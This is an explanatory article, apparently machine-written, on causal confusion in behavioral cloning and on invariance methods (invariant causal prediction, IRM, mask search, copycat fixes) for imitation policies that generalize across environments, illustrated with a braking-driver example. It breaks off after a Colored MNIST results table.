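# Causal invariance methods for imitation policies that generalize across environments

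## Copied policies, new environments and the idea of invariance

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. This suits tasks where a designer cannot easily specify good behavior, or where learning by trial and error would be dangerous, such as driving or medical treatment. The recordings, called demonstrations, show what the expert observed at each moment and what the expert then did. The agent uses them to learn a policy, which is a rule that maps its observations to an action or to probabilities over actions.

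An imitation policy that works where the expert's demonstrations were recorded often does badly in another hospital or city, or even in the same room with the camera at a different angle. Each of these settings is an environment. Causal invariance methods try to fix this failure by comparing demonstrations from several environments and building the policy only on features whose relation to the expert's action stays the same in all of them.

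### Copying the driver

The simplest way to imitate is behavioral cloning, which treats the problem as supervised learning, the fitting of a function to labeled examples. Every recorded moment $t$ supplies one example, with the observation $x_t$ as the input and the expert's action $a_t$ as the label. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, that is, the one that minimizes

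$$-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid x_t).$$

Cloning uses no goal and no model of what happens after the action. It also needs no access to the environment and no further help from the expert, so it can be used in what *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) calls the strictly batch setting, where live experiments are too risky or costly and only a fixed set of recordings is available.

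Suppose a driver comes up behind a slower car and brakes. A camera films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver presses the brake. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, use this scene, with a pedestrian instead of the car ahead, to explain how cloning goes wrong. The light is an effect of braking, but the camera takes many frames a second and a driver who has started to brake usually keeps braking for a while, so the light in one frame predicts the brake in the next. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) describes the scene with probabilities. The chance of braking is close to 1 given that the light is on, and close to 0 given that it is off.

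A network that learns "brake when the light is on" therefore fits the recordings almost perfectly. It does equally well on recordings that the engineers kept out of training, so the usual check doesn't reveal the problem. On the road, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so a policy that waits for the light never brakes. This failure, in which a cloned policy relies on a correlate of the expert's action instead of its cause, is called causal confusion.

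### Inferring what the driver wants

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same recordings but tries to get a reward out of them. The usual framework is the Markov decision process, a model with states $s$, actions $a$, transition dynamics $T(s' \mid s,a)$ (the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action) and a reward $R(s,a)$, a number that measures how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and searches for the policy with the highest expected total,

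$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a common simplification in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a)$. For the driver, the features might be a short gap to the car ahead, a hard jolt and lost time, and the weights express how much the driver minds each. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng used driving as their example because people can drive but have trouble writing down how they trade off such things.

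With a reward in hand, the agent still has to find a policy, by planning or by practice. That extra step is where the two approaches part. Suppose it rains, and the car needs more road to stop. The cloned policy brakes at the gap where the driver used to brake on dry asphalt. A planner that has the driver's reward and a correct model of the wet road works out that braking so late would end in a very short gap, and brakes earlier. The planner pays for this, since it needs either the model or a chance to practise on the wet road. It also needs the right reward, and many rewards fit the same behavior. (A reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior at all, as Arora and Doshi note.)

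### Causes, interventions and spurious features

To explain what cloning got wrong about the light, we need to separate causes from correlates. A structural causal model does this with a set of equations that state how each variable arises from its causes and from independent noise. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, write each equation as $x_i := f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, \epsilon_i)$, where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the direct causes, or causal parents, of $x_i$, and $\epsilon_i$ for everything outside the model that affects it. The sign $:=$ means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, and not the reverse.

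The braking scene needs three equations, if one squeezes the sequence of frames into a single moment:

$$G := U_G, \qquad A := \mathbf{1}[\,G < 20 + U_A\,], \qquad L := f_L(A, U_L).$$

Traffic sets the gap $G$, in metres. The driver brakes ($A=1$) when the gap falls below about twenty metres, and $U_A$ represents moods and lapses of attention. The light $L$ matches the brake except when there are electrical faults, $U_L$. The causes of the action are the variables the expert's decision depends on, here only the gap. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, model a clinic in the same way, with one equation for the physician's prescribing rule and another for the patient's recovery. The expert's decision rule is therefore part of the model, and we can ask whether it changes.

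A spurious feature is an observed variable that correlates with the expert's action in the data but does not cause it. The light is spurious because it is an effect of the action. Other variables are spurious because they share a cause with the action. For example, if rain makes drivers brake earlier and turn on the wipers, moving wipers predict early braking without causing it.

An intervention changes one or more of the equations and leaves the others as they were. A hard intervention fixes a variable at some value, as when a mechanic wires the dashboard light permanently on. A soft intervention changes the variable's equation but lets it still depend on its causes, as when a loose contact makes the light unreliable. The notation $do(L=1)$ means that a hard intervention sets the light on, which is different from observing that it is on. A driver is almost certainly braking if we observe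 the light on, but we learn nothing about the driver by setting it on ourselves, so $P(A=1 \mid do(L=1))$ equals $P(A=1)$, the driver's overall rate of braking.

### What stays the same

Everything else here depends on the principle of independent mechanisms, which Kaddour and colleagues state as follows: an intervention on one variable changes the equation for that variable and no other. If two environments differ by interventions, and none of these changes how the expert decides, then the equation for the action $A$ is the same in both, and so is the distribution of the action given its causes. The action's relation to everything else, such as the light, may change.

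Some invented numbers make this concrete. At a gap of exactly twenty metres the driver brakes half the time, whatever the car. In the first car the light works well: it is on in 99% of the moments when the driver brakes and in 1% of the others. In the second car it has a loose contact, and the figures are 60% and 10%. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the driver is braking at twenty metres:

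| Recordings | Gap alone | Gap, light on | Gap, light off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 50% | 99% | 1% |
| Second car | 50% | 86% | 31% |
| Both cars mixed equally | 50% | 94% | 18% |

Only the column for the gap alone is the same across environments. The bottom row shows what pooled cloning learns from the demonstrations of all environments mixed together. The pooled policy uses the light even though it also observes the gap, because the light carries information about $U_A$, the part of the driver's behavior that the gap cannot predict. In a third car with a dead light, the policy would brake 18% of the time at a distance where the driver brakes half the time. More data from the same two cars would not help, since 18% is the correct braking probability for the mixture when the light is off.

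Conditional invariance means that the distribution of the action given the chosen features is the same in every environment. In the table, the gap has this property, but the gap together with the light does not.

Marginal invariance means that the features have the same distribution in every environment. The gap does not have this property, because twenty-metre gaps are not as common in a city as on a country road.

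Marginal invariance and conditional invariance do not imply each other. If two drivers of different temper met the same gaps on the same road but braked at different distances, marginal invariance would hold and conditional invariance would not. Bica and colleagues assume both, meaning that the state on which the expert acts has the same distribution in every environment, and so does the action given that state. They therefore rule out interventions on the causes of the action. Conditional invariance alone would still hold under such interventions, because heavier traffic, for example, changes the equation for the gap but not the driver's equation.

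Under the invariance principle, causes have stable relations to their effects. An invariance method reasons in the other direction, observing which relations are stable and guessing from them which variables are causes. If every car in the data had an equally reliable light, the light's relation to the expert's action would be as stable as the gap's, and the method could not tell which was the cause. Bica and colleagues therefore require each training environment to correspond to an intervention on something other than the causes. The imitator must also be able to observe the causes, because a hidden confounder can make the guess wrong. A hidden confounder is a variable that influences both the expert's action and the outcome or observations but that the imitator cannot observe. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the best-known method for finding stable relations, looks for a representation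 on which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment.

### Four kinds of change

Bica and colleagues describe an environment by its observations, actions, transition function, reward and discount factor. Their definition keeps only the actions and the discount factor the same across environments, so a new environment can differ in its observations, transition function or reward, and in how often each situation comes up.

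Spurious features may change in a new environment. For example, the new car may have its brake indicator light in another place or have no light, or the scenery outside may be different. A spurious feature may also behave differently over time, such as a light that stays on for two seconds after the driver releases the brake, provided that everything the driver acts on behaves as before.

*Changed frequency of states.* When the car moves from the country to the city, short gaps that were rare in the recordings become common. The frequency of states can also change without a move. As de Haan and colleagues point out, the expert's actions produce the states in training and the imitator's actions produce them in use, so an imitator that brakes a little late will reach distances the driver never allowed. Cloning has no data for those distances. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement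 Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) formally defines a cloned policy as one that picks an action at random in states the expert never visited.

*Changed transition dynamics.* The same action in the same state leads to a different next state, for example because the road is wet or the brakes are worn. Some researchers, including Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also count the distribution of starting states as part of the dynamics. This section keeps the two separate because a driver can meet many more short gaps on a road with the same grip.

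The goal changes if the car becomes an ambulance with a patient on board, because a smooth ride then matters more than a quick one. Bica and colleagues' notation lets the reward function vary between environments, but they require the task to stay the same, which excludes this case.

### The claim for rewards

What an agent learns in some environments is portable if it still yields good behavior in a new one, and rewards are usually considered more portable than policies. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi trace the argument to Russell and argue that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, likely makes a learned policy unusable, with no straightforward way to revise it, while the reward remains valid. Fu, Luo and Levine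 (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the policy "a less portable representation for transfer". Villin and colleagues still contrast a cloned policy "tied to its training dynamics" with a reward that "can, in principle, transfer".

An inferred reward can also fail to carry over. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a 2018 survey, describes a reward for placing the feet of a four-legged robot that generalizes to other terrain, but it notes that for handling objects, a reward is often hard to recover in the first place.

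These statements compare the learned reward with policies in general, or with plain clones. A policy that uses only the causes of the expert's action is a stronger comparison, since the dashboard light can no longer mislead it. The wet road is a harder test. A driver who notices the rain brakes earlier, so a change in the dynamics may also change the equation for the driver's action, and recordings from dry roads may not contain enough information to learn how that equation applies to wet ones. Can invariance close the gap between a copied policy and a learned reward, and if so, for which of the four kinds of change?

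## Causal confusion in cloned policies

A cloned policy can drive worse when it is given more information. In the dashboard example, de Haan and colleagues train two identical networks on the same recordings, one with the whole camera image and the other with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error, but only the network without the dashboard drives well on the road. This would be surprising in ordinary supervised learning, where the test data resemble the training data and a correlate that helped in training still helps. An imitator's own actions, however, determine part of its test data, so the correlate may stop helping.

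De Haan and colleagues model the previous state and action as a common cause of every variable in the current frame. The expert's next action depends on some of these variables and only correlates with the others. When the imitator takes over, the distribution of all the variables shifts, and they treat this shift as an intervention on the state. They prove that a policy can respond to every such intervention as the expert would only if it uses the right set of causes, assuming that every statistical independence in the data comes from the causal structure and not from coincidence.

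### Adding the previous action

To provoke the failure, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observation in five standard tasks: MountainCar (a weak car has to get up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, they inserted the action into the list of numbers that makes up the observation, at a position unknown to the learner. In the games, they drew it on the screen as a symbol. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same demonstrations with random noise in place of the previous action, or with the original images.

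All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Policies that did not see the previous action earned rewards closer to the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had lower error on held-out recordings but scored lower in play.

They also reproduce a comparison by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game GTA V with and without a history of the car's own past positions:

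| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the recorded actions. The policy with history predicts the expert better but drives about half as far. The collision counts vary a lot, so the distance is more convincing. De Haan and colleagues interpret this table as evidence of causal confusion. Wang and colleagues did not attribute the drop in performance to it, and the table alone doesn't rule out other explanations.

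### One network for every set of causes

Suppose an observation consists of $n$ separate variables, such as the gap, the light and the wipers. Each variable either is a cause of the expert's action or is not, so there are $2^n$ candidate sets of causes. With 30 variables that makes more than a billion, far too many to train a network for each. de Haan and colleagues train a single network that covers them all. They write a candidate set as a mask $G$, a list of $n$ zeros and ones with a one for every variable that the set counts as a cause. During training they draw masks at random, all equally likely, and multiply the observation by the mask so that the excluded variables become zero. The network receives the result together with the mask itself, and training minimizes

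$$\mathbb{E}_G\big[\,\ell\big(f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G]),\, A\big)\big],$$

where $\odot$ is multiplication element by element and $\ell$ is the prediction error. Without the mask as an input, the network could not distinguish a light that is off from a light that the mask has hidden.

After training, fixing the mask at $(1,0,0)$ gives a policy that brakes based only on the gap, and $(0,1,0)$ gives one that brakes based only on the light. Both may fit the recordings well, so choosing between them requires more evidence. On MountainCar, a standard statistical test on the recordings rejected every variable as a cause, including the true ones. De Haan and colleagues propose two ways to get this additional evidence.

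If an expert is available, the mixture of all the masked policies first acts in the environment to collect states. The expert then labels only the states where the masked policies disagree most about the action. For example, they disagree when the gap is short and the dashboard is unlit, because the gap policy brakes and the light policy does not. Masks whose policies match the expert's labels then become more probable.

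If no expert is available, the algorithm draws a mask, runs its policy for one episode and records the return, which is the sum of the rewards. Masks with higher returns become more likely to be drawn later.

Both searches avoid trying all $2^n$ masks by fitting a linear score, with one weight $w_i$ per variable, to the results so far. They include variable $i$ in the next mask with probability $\sigma(w_i/\tau)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and $\tau$ controls how random the draws are. At the end, each search keeps the most probable mask.

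Scoring returns worked better than asking the expert. On MountainCar and Hopper, after tens of episodes, it recovered the true causes and came close to the policy that never saw the previous action. On the Atari games, it matched that policy in Pong and UpNDown and improved on plain cloning in Enduro. Dropout, which Bansal and colleagues had proposed for driving, trains with the same random masks and then uses all the inputs at once. It helped on MountainCar and Hopper, though much less than scoring returns did, and among the Atari games it helped only in UpNDown.

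The expert-query search earned more reward than DAgger with far fewer queries. DAgger, which repeatedly asks the expert to label the states that the learner reaches and retrains on them, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. On the Atari games, however, expert queries did not work, which de Haan and colleagues attributed to agreement with the expert being an imperfect proxy for reward. Hopper was also used to test GAIL, which practises in the environment until its trajectories resemble the expert's. GAIL did about equally well with and without the previous action as an input, but it took some 1,500 episodes.

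The method also needs each variable to represent one thing, because no mask can keep the gap and drop the light if a single number mixes them. De Haan and colleagues used a β-VAE for the games. This network compresses an image into a short list of numbers (30 for Pong and Enduro, 50 for UpNDown), and its training encourages each number to represent a separate aspect of the scene. When they scrambled the MountainCar variables with a fixed rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with returns and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

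This method works within one environment. An invariance method would compare recordings from several cars, whereas de Haan and colleagues change who drives the same car. When a masked policy acts, its rule replaces the driver's equation for the action, so the light follows the policy's braking instead of the driver's. This is an intervention, and a mask found this way should carry over to a car with its light in another place, although none of the five tasks tests this. The search also needs information that plain cloning does not. One version needs an expert to query, and the other needs a reward signal, though only one number per episode, whereas inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward.

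### A rival diagnosis

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, attribute the same failures to covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use, rather than to causal confusion. They point out that a confounder creates trouble when the learner cannot observe it, but in de Haan and colleagues' experiments the learner can observe the supposed confounder, which is the previous state and action. Plain cloning would therefore find the right policy given unlimited data and an expert who visits every kind of state. On their account, feedback drives the covariate shift because the learner's actions shape its next inputs. A car that brakes once by mistake then observes that it has just braked, and so keeps braking.

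Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and a cloned policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the states the expert visits. In the worst case, one mistake leads to unfamiliar states and further mistakes, and the expected number of mistakes grows like $T^2\epsilon$. If an expert labels the states that the clone reaches, the number grows only like $T\epsilon$. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the first bound allows a mistake at every step, and the second allows about one in the whole task.

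How bad things get depends on two conditions, which Spencer and colleagues use to distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Can the learner's class of policies express the expert's? | Does the expert visit every state the learner will reach? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Plain cloning with much data and a flexible network |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, with at least some small probability | Recorded demonstrations plus a simulator |
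| Hard | No | No | An expert who answers queries, as in DAgger |

For the Goldilocks regime, they propose a family of algorithms called ALICE. The simplest version runs the current policy in the simulator and estimates how often it visits each state relative to the expert. It then retrains the policy on the same demonstrations, weighting each one by that ratio. A state that the policy reaches five times as often as the expert does counts five times as much. The new policy visits different states, so the procedure repeats. Under the regime's assumptions, and with accurate ratios, the total error grows only like $T\epsilon$ without further queries to the expert.

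Spencer and colleagues have little experimental support for ALICE, because they found hardly any benchmark where plain cloning left room for improvement. With 25 demonstrations, cloning matched the expert's score of 500 on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), and scored 4,605 against the expert's 4,487 on HalfCheetah and 3,258 against 3,554 on Hopper. They also report that they repeated experiments from earlier papers that had found weak cloning, including de Haan and colleagues', and got reasonable results with better optimization and other network designs. This is a serious objection to those experiments, since a badly trained network can look causally confused.

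Both accounts predict that the car will keep braking, but they imply different remedies. If Spencer and colleagues are right, enough data from the same car would fix the problem. de Haan and colleagues' own results partly support this, since more demonstrations closed the gap on some tasks. But the argument assumes that the imitator observes everything that influences the expert's actions. The braking table in the previous section does not meet this assumption, because no camera records the driver's moods and lapses. Spencer and colleagues accept that an unobserved confounder would harm the policy even with unlimited data. Their remedies are also too narrow to make a policy portable. Reweighting the demonstrations helps in the environment that the simulator copies, but it does not train the policy to ignore a light that the next car lacks.

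### Copycats

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, focus on one spurious feature, the expert's previous action. A single camera frame doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, so engineers often give the policy several past frames, which also reveal what the expert just did. If a recorded driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green, a policy that repeats the previous action predicts every moment of the recording correctly except the moment of setting off, but on the road it never sets off. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem and expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can recover them from past observations. They note that de Haan and colleagues' experiments are all of this type.

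One test of whether cloned policies copy their previous actions used six simulated robot tasks, with velocities hidden so that the policy needed history. The policy was cloned from an expert and saw two frames at a time. A separate network then learned to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six tasks the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's; on Hopper the error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. The clone tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward on tasks where this difference was larger. Some HalfCheetah clones never started to move.

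Their remedy uses only the recordings. An encoder turns the frames into features, a decoder predicts the next action from those features, and a third network, the adversary, tries to work out the previous action. Training rewards the encoder when the adversary fails. Removing everything about the previous action would go too far, because it resembles the next one. The adversary therefore also receives the next action as an input, so the encoder gains nothing by deleting information that the two actions share. A further penalty limits how much information the features carry overall. The average rewards on three of the tasks were:

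| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from two frames | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Adversarial training | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| Search over masks, 100 interactions | 145 | 474 | 714 |
| DAgger, 100 queries | 978 | 701 | 1,080 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

De Haan and colleagues' search over masks did worse than plain cloning here, probably because the β-VAE could not separate these observations into clean variables. It could not run on the two tasks with the largest observations. The adversarial method does well without any interaction, but only because Wen and colleagues specified which feature was spurious. It would not identify a spurious feature such as a dashboard light or a background object by itself. Wen and colleagues also report no significant gain yet on tasks with images.

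### Random starts and missing cubes

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, identify spurious features without rewards or expert queries. They use the state in which a demonstration begins, which a teacher can often control. Later in a drive, nearly all the variables correlate because they share a past. At the first moment, the only past they share is the process that set up the scene, and a teacher who draws the starting state at random removes that too. In the braking example, the teacher would place the car at random distances behind the slower one, so the driver's first actions would depend on the gap and not on the light.

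For each observed feature, the algorithm looks for a state variable that is statistically related both to that feature at the first step and to the expert's actions over the next few steps. If it finds none, it masks the feature. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, this almost never masks a feature that the expert really uses, though the algorithm may still keep some spurious features. The proof assumes, among other things, that the expert reacts only to features that reflect the underlying state and follows the same rule at every step. Pfrommer and colleagues tested the algorithm on CartPole and on Reacher, a two-joint arm, with the previous action shown as the color of a square or the position of a dot. It beat plain cloning on both and came close to masking by hand, though less close on Reacher. These are small tests, and the method needs recordings of the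 true state as well as cleanly separated features.

Robot manipulation is a harder case. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a cloned policy that predicts a sequence of upcoming movements from camera images. In the paper's simulation, a two-armed robot picks up a red cube with its right arm and passes it to its left. Every demonstration had six other cubes in the same places on the table. ACT completed the transfer in 89% of trials with those cubes present, but in only 23% when they were removed.

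Causal-ACT applies de Haan and colleagues' random masks to the image features, then searches for the best mask by running the policy and scoring episode rewards. It completed 96% of transfers with the extra cubes present and 82% without them. The 88% in the paper's text is the rate at which the robot touched the cube. Training with masks accounted for part of the gain, since a randomly drawn mask already gave 48%. The search accounted for the rest, though it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible masks because there are 153,600 image features.

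Chen and colleagues also argue that the variables need not be cleanly separated. They prove that the expert's rule, as a function of its causes, remains well defined even when the observed features influence each other. But the proof doesn't resolve de Haan and colleagues' concern that a single feature may contain both a cause and a spurious signal.

The comparison with domain randomization matters more for the invariance question. Domain randomization means training on deliberately varied scenes. Chen and colleagues trained ACT by plain cloning on demonstrations with varying numbers, colors and positions of extra cubes, then tested it without extra cubes. When every training scene had six extra cubes, the policy transferred the red cube in 34% of tests. When the number ranged evenly from one to six, it succeeded in 91%, the best result in the study and better than Causal-ACT, even though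 no training scene matched the test scene. Chen and colleagues stress that Causal-ACT needs no additional demonstrations and nobody to design the variation.

### Asking people for the causes

Another approach uses information from the demonstrator, who usually knows what mattered. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) records where experts look while they play or drive, turns the gaze points into a map of the image, and adds a penalty to the cloning loss when the network's activity is distributed differently from the map. The trained policy needs no gaze data. In 15 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, GABRIL scored on average 27.1% above plain cloning, against 17.9% for the best single competing method. The gain varied widely between games. The score rose from 263 to 437 in DemonAttack but did not improve in RoadRunner. In CARLA, a driving simulator,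 the gain was about 8% on both familiar and unfamiliar routes.

The method's theory assumes that the expert's gaze is invariant to changes in the spurious features. Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that experts sometimes look at distractions, and they say the method is not designed for the copycat problem, because gaze marks regions of an image while the copycat shortcut relies on patterns over time.

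*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) lets the teacher attach physical markers to the objects that matter and describe the task in words while demonstrating it. In the paper's example, a robot learning to fetch a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl may learn to reach for the spot beside the bowl. *CIVIL* uses the markers and words only to train the features on which the policy acts. Dai and colleagues report that robots trained this way did better than several alternatives, especially in new situations, and that users needed fewer demonstrations and less time overall. The method requires a teacher who knows the causes and can point them out. Moving the bowl between demonstrations would give the robot similar information, because the teacher would still reach for the cup wherever the bowl stood.

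## Invariant risk minimization and its limits

Moving the bowl between demonstrations, or recording the same driver in two cars, varies the spurious features while the expert's rule stays the same. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced invariant causal prediction, a statistical procedure that uses such variation to look for the causes of any variable one wants to predict. For an imitator, that variable is the expert's action $A$.

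### Testing every set of features

The method assumes that some set $S^*$ of the observed variables satisfies, in every environment $e$,

$$A^e = \mu + \gamma^* \cdot X^e_{S^*} + \varepsilon^e,$$

where the constant $\mu$ and the weights $\gamma^*$ are the same everywhere, and the noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of the variables in $S^*$ and has the same distribution everywhere. The observed variables themselves may have any distribution. Peters and colleagues prove for linear structural causal models that the direct causes of the action form such a set, provided that no environment intervenes on the action's own equation.

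For every subset of the variables, including the empty set, the procedure tests whether a regression of the action on that subset has the same weights and the same spread of errors in all environments. It then reports the variables common to all the subsets that pass. With tests at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% probability that every reported variable is a cause. This is because the true set of causes is among the subsets tested and passes with at least that probability, and when it passes, no variable outside it can be common to all the passing subsets. The procedure doesn't require knowing which variables changed between the environments.

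A gap and a dashboard light give four subsets to test. Suppose two cars drive the same roads and differ only in how reliable their lights are. Both subsets that contain the light fail. The gap alone passes, but so does the empty set, because the driver brakes equally often in both cars. The two subsets that pass share no variables, so the procedure reports no causes. If the second car drives in a city, where short gaps are common, the overall rate of braking changes, so the empty set fails and the procedure reports the gap.

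Invariant causal prediction can identify a cause of the action only if the environments disturb the causes or something upstream of them. Bica and colleagues rule out such disturbances. Under their assumptions, the action has the same distribution in every environment, so the empty set is invariant and the procedure would identify no causes.

It also finds nothing in a single environment, for the same reason. Peters and colleagues show that splitting a single recording into several artificial environments preserves the error guarantee if the split is based on something the action does not influence, such as the time of day. Splitting by whether the light was on would break the guarantee, because the action influences the light.

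Two practical problems make this method hard to use for a policy that drives from a camera. The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, as it did for de Haan and colleagues' masks. Individual pixels are also not plausible causes of the driver's actions, so there is no list of variables to take subsets of.

### From subsets to a learned representation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, let a network find the variables. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) solves

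$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

The representation $\Phi$ turns an observation into features, and $w$ turns the features into a prediction. We can think of $w$ as the last layer of the network and $\Phi$ as everything before it. The composition $w\circ\Phi$ applies $\Phi$ first, then $w$. $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ is the set of training environments, and $R^e$ is the average prediction error, or risk, in environment $e$. The constraint requires that if we froze $\Phi$ and retrained the last layer on data from any single training environment, no alternative $\bar w$ would have lower risk there than the shared $w$.

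For squared error and the usual classification loss, this requires the average of the target, given the features, to be the same in every environment where those feature values occur. That is conditional invariance for a yes-or-no action, but a little weaker for a graded action, because the spread around the average may still differ between environments.

The problem has two levels, since evaluating a single candidate $\Phi$ means solving a separate training problem for each environment. An obvious shortcut would be to penalize the distance between $w$ and the best last layer of each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues show why this fails: a representation can shrink the feature for the light almost to nothing, and the best last layer simply multiplies it back up, so the penalty jumps at the very solution one is looking for. They use a gradient instead. For linear predictors they prove that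 nothing is lost by fixing $w$ at the single number 1, which gives the practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 .$$

Now $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier. The gradient $\nabla_{w|w=1.0}$ measures how the error in environment $e$ would change if we scaled all the predictions slightly up or down, and it is zero when no such rescaling helps. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight on invariance relative to accuracy, and $\lambda=0$ gives back pooled training.

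### Braking as a regression

The paper's running example translates directly into the car. Let $s$ be how urgently the traffic calls for braking, $a$ the pressure on the pedal and $l$ the brightness of a dashboard light, each measured as a deviation from its average. The urgency $s$ has variance $v$. The driver's pressure is $a = s + \text{noise}$, again with variance $v$, and the light is $l = a + \text{noise}$ with variance 1. The environments differ only in $v$, which is 10 in one car and 20 in another. A least-squares fit of $a$ gives these weights:

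| Inputs | Car with $v=10$ | Car with $v=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency alone | 1 | 1 |
| Light alone | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Urgency and light | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

In general, the weights in the last row are $1/(v+1)$ on urgency and $v/(v+1)$ on the light. The noisier the driver, the more information the light adds about the pedal beyond what the traffic provides. Only the fit that uses urgency alone is the same in both cars.

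Training on the pooled data from both cars gives urgency a weight of 0.06 and the light a weight of 0.94. On the recordings, this fit has a mean squared error below 1 in both cars, while the fit on urgency alone has errors of 10 and 20. If the light then sticks at its average level, the pooled fit presses the pedal a sixteenth as hard as the traffic requires, and its errors rise to about 19 and 38.

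To see what IRMv1 does, take any prediction of the form $\alpha s+\beta l$ and let the risk be half the mean squared error. The gradient in a car with variance $v$ is then

$$\big[(\alpha+\beta)(\alpha+\beta-1)+\beta(\beta-1)\big]\,v+\beta^2 .$$

This is a straight line in $v$, so it can be zero at both 10 and 20 only if it is zero everywhere. That requires $\beta=0$ and $\alpha$ equal to 0 or 1. Only two fits pass, one that follows urgency alone and one that never predicts braking, and the first has lower error. The pooled fit fails because its gradient is +0.29 in the first car and −0.29 in the second, so its error would fall if its predictions were scaled down in the first car and up in the second.

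The penalty needs a large weight, though, because these gradients are small compared with the reduction in prediction error from using the light. The objective ranks the causal fit above the pooled one only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 80. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code gives the penalty 100,000 times the weight of the error.

The rival approaches that *Invariant Risk Minimization* considers all fail on this example. Under mild technical conditions, minimizing the largest error over the environments is equivalent to pooling them with different proportions, so the light keeps its large weight. Requiring marginal invariance excludes $s$ itself, because its variance changes. Invariant causal prediction rejects even the correct set, because it requires the driver's noise to stay the same across environments, and here the noise changes.

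### Colored digits

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its method on Colored MNIST, a version of a standard set of handwritten digits in which each image is red or green. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately flipped, so a classifier that uses only shape can be at most 75% accurate. Color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment, so it predicts the label better than shape does in training but is badly misleading in the test.

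| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without color | 75% | 75% |

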